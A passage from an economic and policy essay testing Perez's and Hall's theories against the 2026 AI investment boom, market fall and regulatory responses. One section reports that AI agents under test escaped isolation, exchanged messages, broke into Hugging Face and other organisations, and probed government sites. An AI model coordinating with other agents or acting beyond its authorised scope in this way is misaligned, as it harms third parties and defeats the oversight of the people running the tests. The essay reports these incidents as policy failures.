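These explanations are plausible, but Perez offers them after the event and for a single case. Earlier surges also had unusual contexts, such as colonies that bought the products of ageing industries. If context can delay a golden age by twenty years, a government cannot use the theory to predict how long it will have to wait. In *The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions*, Perez lists the unusual length of the process among the questions her next book has to answer. She also writes that installation ends in "one or more crashes", so a third crash would fit the theory as well as the first two did.

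Not everyone agrees that the golden age is late. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, admires Perez's theory but thinks deployment has already happened. On that reading, the crash of 2000 cleared away weak companies and left Google, Amazon and others to spread the technology to billions of people. If so, Perez was right about the crash but wrong about institutions, because deployment went ahead without anything like the New Deal.

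Forecasts based on her theory have been hard to check. In the years after the 2008 crash, strategy+business used it to suggest that the malaise that began in 2007 might be about to end if the world's main decision-makers acted together. They did not, so the forecast was never tested.

### The AI investment boom

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined planned capital spending for 2026, mainly on data centres and chips, at $720–740 billion. In January, their plans totalled about $640 billion.

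The table shows how quickly the spending has outgrown the companies' income. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending. The bond figures are from the credit-rating agency Fitch, as reported in the German article *KI-Anleihen* (2026). The other figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, though the 2025 cloud figure is calculated from the growth rate.

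| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, third quarter | $113 billion | $207 billion |
| Free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, third quarter | +$36.4 billion | −$45.2 billion |
| Sales of Amazon's cloud business, third quarter | about $33 billion | $46 billion |
| Bonds sold by the four companies and Oracle | about $108 billion | about $277 billion (to 11 November) |

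Other counts of the debt are higher because the firms that compile them include different things. The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high* reports that the same five companies had sold more than $370 billion of bonds by 4 November, about a fifth of all the bonds sold that year by American companies with good credit. In June, Morgan Stanley expected AI-related borrowing worldwide to exceed $570 billion in 2026, according to Austin Globe's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

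The borrowing makes the AI boom look more like Perez's pattern than it did two years ago. She expects financiers, not established companies, to lead the installation period, but the boom's leaders are among the most profitable companies in the world, and at first they paid mostly from their own earnings. Those earnings are no longer enough. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) found that the five companies together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in a single quarter than their operations brought in, and that only Microsoft covered its own spending.

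The companies that sell AI models are growing very fast from a smaller base. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion, less than a fifth of what the four large companies plan to spend.

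### The fall of November 2026

AI shares reached a record in early October, then fell sharply in the first week of November after the Democrats won the congressional midterm elections. Investors feared that they would delay data-centre construction, and higher interest rates had already made it difficult for smaller AI companies to borrow. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 per cent on 5 November, and that the Nasdaq 100 was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

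The fall continued through the month. Investors worried about scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive faced questions about chips that had reached China. They also worried about circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customers. At its lowest point the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, was more than 11 per cent below its October record, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). By 1 December the index had recovered about half the loss, though Nvidia's shares were still down about 34 per cent.

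Then prices fell again. On 4 December, Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that Nvidia was down 8.1 per cent in afternoon trading, after the Wall Street Journal said that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026), the S&P 500 closed 1.4 per cent lower that day, about 7 per cent below its record.

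This is not yet a crash of the kind Perez means. American shares lost almost nine-tenths of their value between 1929 and 1932. In November 2026 investors were still willing to buy shares in a newly listed AI company, Anthropic, which went public at $83 a share. The price was about $111 on 1 December, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Employers cut slightly more jobs in November than they added, but manufacturing was growing well, so there was no clear recession.

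The order of events also fits poorly with Perez's sequence, in which a crash makes voters angry and the voters make governments act. In this case, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the market fell after voters had backed limits on data centres. Perez could answer that inequality and displacement also make people angry during installation, and that in her scheme the turning point began years ago. Both answers are consistent with her work, but they mean that a crash, if one comes, would not have started the political change.

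### A bubble, or spending that will pay

Economists usually define a bubble by comparing an asset's price with the cash it will bring its owner. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of the expected cash and B is the rest. Nobody can observe F directly, so someone who thinks AI will do a large share of office work will calculate a high F and see no bubble.

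A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion this year on equipment that lasts five years, and need a return of 10 per cent a year. The equal yearly payment that recovers the money is

730 × 0.1 / (1 − 1.1^(−5)) ≈ $190 billion

If the equipment lasts eight years, the payment falls to about $140 billion. If it is obsolete in three, the payment rises to about $290 billion. Customers would have to cover this as well as the cost of electricity and staff, and next year's spending would add another payment. Some of the money is not spent on AI, so the amount AI customers would have to cover is somewhat lower.

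Amazon's results show that the target is not absurd. Its cloud sales in the third quarter were about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $52 billion at an annual rate. By the same calculation, all $220 billion of its planned 2026 spending needs about $58 billion a year. The extra sales came mostly from equipment that Amazon had bought earlier, when it was spending less. But running costs must come out of those sales, and some of the customers are AI companies that pay with investors' money.

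The demand also looked solid between May and July 2026, when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut their AI budget, and 73 per cent expected to raise it. Fund managers were gloomier in November. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS also cites, 52 per cent of them expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months. The executives answered before the autumn's falls, which may partly explain the difference.

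Optimists also point out that the S&P 500 traded at only about 17 times its companies' expected profits in early December, the lowest ratio since 2023, compared with around 24 at the height of the dot-com boom. This is reassuring only if the profit forecasts are sound, and an investment boom can inflate them. When Amazon buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia records the profit on the sale at once, while Amazon spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise while the spending grows and come under pressure when it stops.

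Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. As of May 2026, they saw warning signs in privately held developers of large models, companies that sell AI applications at thin margins, and speculative data-centre projects, while the largest infrastructure suppliers already had high revenues and profits. Bond investors have since made a similar distinction. In November, they asked Meta for 2.2 percentage points more than the American government pays on a thirty-year bond, and *KI-Anleihen* reports that a bond of CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips, had fallen to about 75 per cent of its face value.

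Share prices can rise and then fall even when investors behave sensibly, according to a model by the economists Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi that Wang and Chen cite. In the model, while a technology is small, its failure would hurt only the people who backed it, and they can spread that risk across other investments. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, nobody can spread the risk, so investors demand a higher return and pay less for the shares.

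The effect on institutions depends less on whether the prices are irrational than on who would lose if they collapsed. The smaller companies that have borrowed most are the most likely to fail. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could then buy data centres cheaply, just as strong producers do in Perez's account. A crash might therefore give more power to the companies that a government would most want to regulate. Ministers would have little to bargain with unless taxpayers paid for a rescue.

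### The incidents of 2026 as a failure of policy

In Hall's account, a paradigm shift requires a failure that the prevailing ideas cannot easily explain. In American AI policy, the prevailing idea has been that developers can test their models for dangerous abilities on their own premises and largely police themselves. Several events in 2026 cast doubt on that idea.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity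 tests*). In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had probed US government websites.

Whether these events count as an anomaly depends on how people describe them. A company can say that someone misconfigured a test and engineers have fixed it, which keeps the idea of self-policing intact. A critic can cite the same events as evidence that the companies cannot contain what they build. Hall would expect officials to prefer the company's description for as long as they can.

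### Sorting the responses

Hall devised his three orders of change (in settings, instruments and goals) for governments, but they also apply reasonably well to companies that write their own rules.

The companies' pauses were changes of setting, because they slowed the work for a while without changing its purpose. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training. In September, OpenAI went further. It suspended most work in which its most capable models use tools, and shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It promised to resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards.

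In the White House Accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed with President Donald Trump to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press called this an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. The accord is still a second-order change, though a weak one, because it introduced new instruments, including an outside auditor that most of these companies did not have to accept before.

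State laws are stronger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Both laws are new instruments, and the states had settled on them before the summer's break-ins, so the break-ins cannot have prompted them.

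Anthropic's change to its safety policy is harder to classify. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version built on published roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The roadmaps are new instruments, but Anthropic also put keeping up with rivals above its promise to pause, and Hall treats a new ranking of goals as third-order change. No public failure preceded the new policy, which was a move away from caution. Six months later, the break-ins led Anthropic to pause some of its work anyway.

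The most ambitious response is so far only a proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. Adopting the whole programme would be a third-order change for a government that had previously tried to speed up AI development, because it would now be trying to limit that speed.

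### Whether any government has changed its goals

Most of the evidence is against institutions changing before a crisis. In the same week as the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The British government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on the most advanced models. The European Union has delayed some of its AI rules but kept their aims.

The old experts have not lost their standing either, which Hall expects to happen before the goals change. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that governments still value their advice. There are some early signs of a wider argument. A senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, began to investigate the leading companies. Axios reported in *FTC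 probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the FTC investigation started before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in.

The best candidate for a change of goals is American states' policy on data centres. For years states competed to attract them, often with tax exemptions. An investment analyst quoted in CNA's *Wall Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO* said in early December that Democratic governors were putting restrictions on them. A state that used to want as many data centres as possible and now wants fewer has changed its goal.

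The restrictions on data centres respond mainly to residents' complaints about electricity, water and having a data centre next door, and have little to do with agents that escape from tests. This resembles the pattern that Baumgartner and Jones found in nuclear power, where opponents won by changing what the issue was about. The restrictions may not last, since they are recent and a governor who needs jobs could drop them.

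### Institutions that changed without a crisis

History has several cases in which governments built new institutions around a technology before anything had gone badly wrong.

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines, although no accident had happened. The agency paid for much of the research, so it could make scientists comply by threatening to cut their grants. Amodei's proposal is similar in spirit, but AI companies raise their own money, so no agency can enforce rules on them in this way.

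British law on human embryos took longer. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. A committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported in 1984, and in 1985 a bill to ban embryo research altogether won a large majority in its first main vote but ran out of parliamentary time. In 1990 Parliament created a licensing authority and banned research on embryos more than 14 days old. The subject was bitterly contested, but there was no disaster before the law passed. The 12-year interval was much shorter than the lag Perez expects, probably because the law covered one technology and a small number of clinics.

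In both cases, governments created new instruments for a new field, which neither Perez nor Hall rules out. American airline regulation is a harder case for Hall because the goal itself changed. From 1938 a federal board set fares and decided which airlines could fly each route, to keep the industry stable. In 1978 Congress chose competition instead, and the board closed at the end of 1984. No wave of airline failures had forced Congress to act. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, charged about half as much for similar distances, and Senate hearings in 1975 drew attention to the difference.

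Hall's defenders can fairly reply that the inflation of the 1970s had damaged the reputation of regulation in general, and that Alfred Kahn, an economist critical of the old system, was appointed to run the board. The board's experts did lose the argument, but they lost it because of a price comparison that any passenger could understand. The same could happen with AI if neighbouring states or countries adopted different rules and one set plainly worked better.

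### What would refute each theory

Perez's claim that the crash comes first would be weakened if governments carried out reforms as large as those of the 1930s while AI shares were still rising and the economy was growing. A new national system for sharing the income from AI would be large enough. She could reply that the crashes of 2000 and 2008 had already opened the turning point. To make the claim testable, she would have to say now whether those crashes were enough or another has to come. If she says they were enough, she would have to explain why the expected reforms have not followed in the 18 years since 2008.

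A severe AI crash with no reform after it would weaken her theory but not refute it, since she holds that politicians may waste the opportunity. It would be the third crash without a rebuilding, and the link between crashes and rebuilding would then rest mainly on the 1930s and on older cases with much poorer records.

Hall's theory would fail if a government changed its goals while the experts who had defended the old ones were still in authority. AI could produce such a case quite soon. If the United States set binding limits on the speed of AI development because Amodei and Altman had asked for them, the goal would have changed on the insiders' advice, with no rival group replacing them. Testing the theory would require recording beforehand whose forecasts officials rely on and whom they appoint, so that nobody could decide afterwards that the insiders must have lost their authority.

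Hall would also be wrong if the goals of employment policy changed through a long series of amendments, and officials had justified each one by the old goals. The gradualists expect this. Their view would be weaker if a crash or a scandal led several rich countries to replace their labour or welfare systems within two or three years, instead of extending them.

Those who think AI is unlike every earlier technology would be wrong if AI came to do most research and governments still took decades to respond. AI does not yet do most research, so November's share prices and the summer's break-ins are not evidence for or against their forecast.
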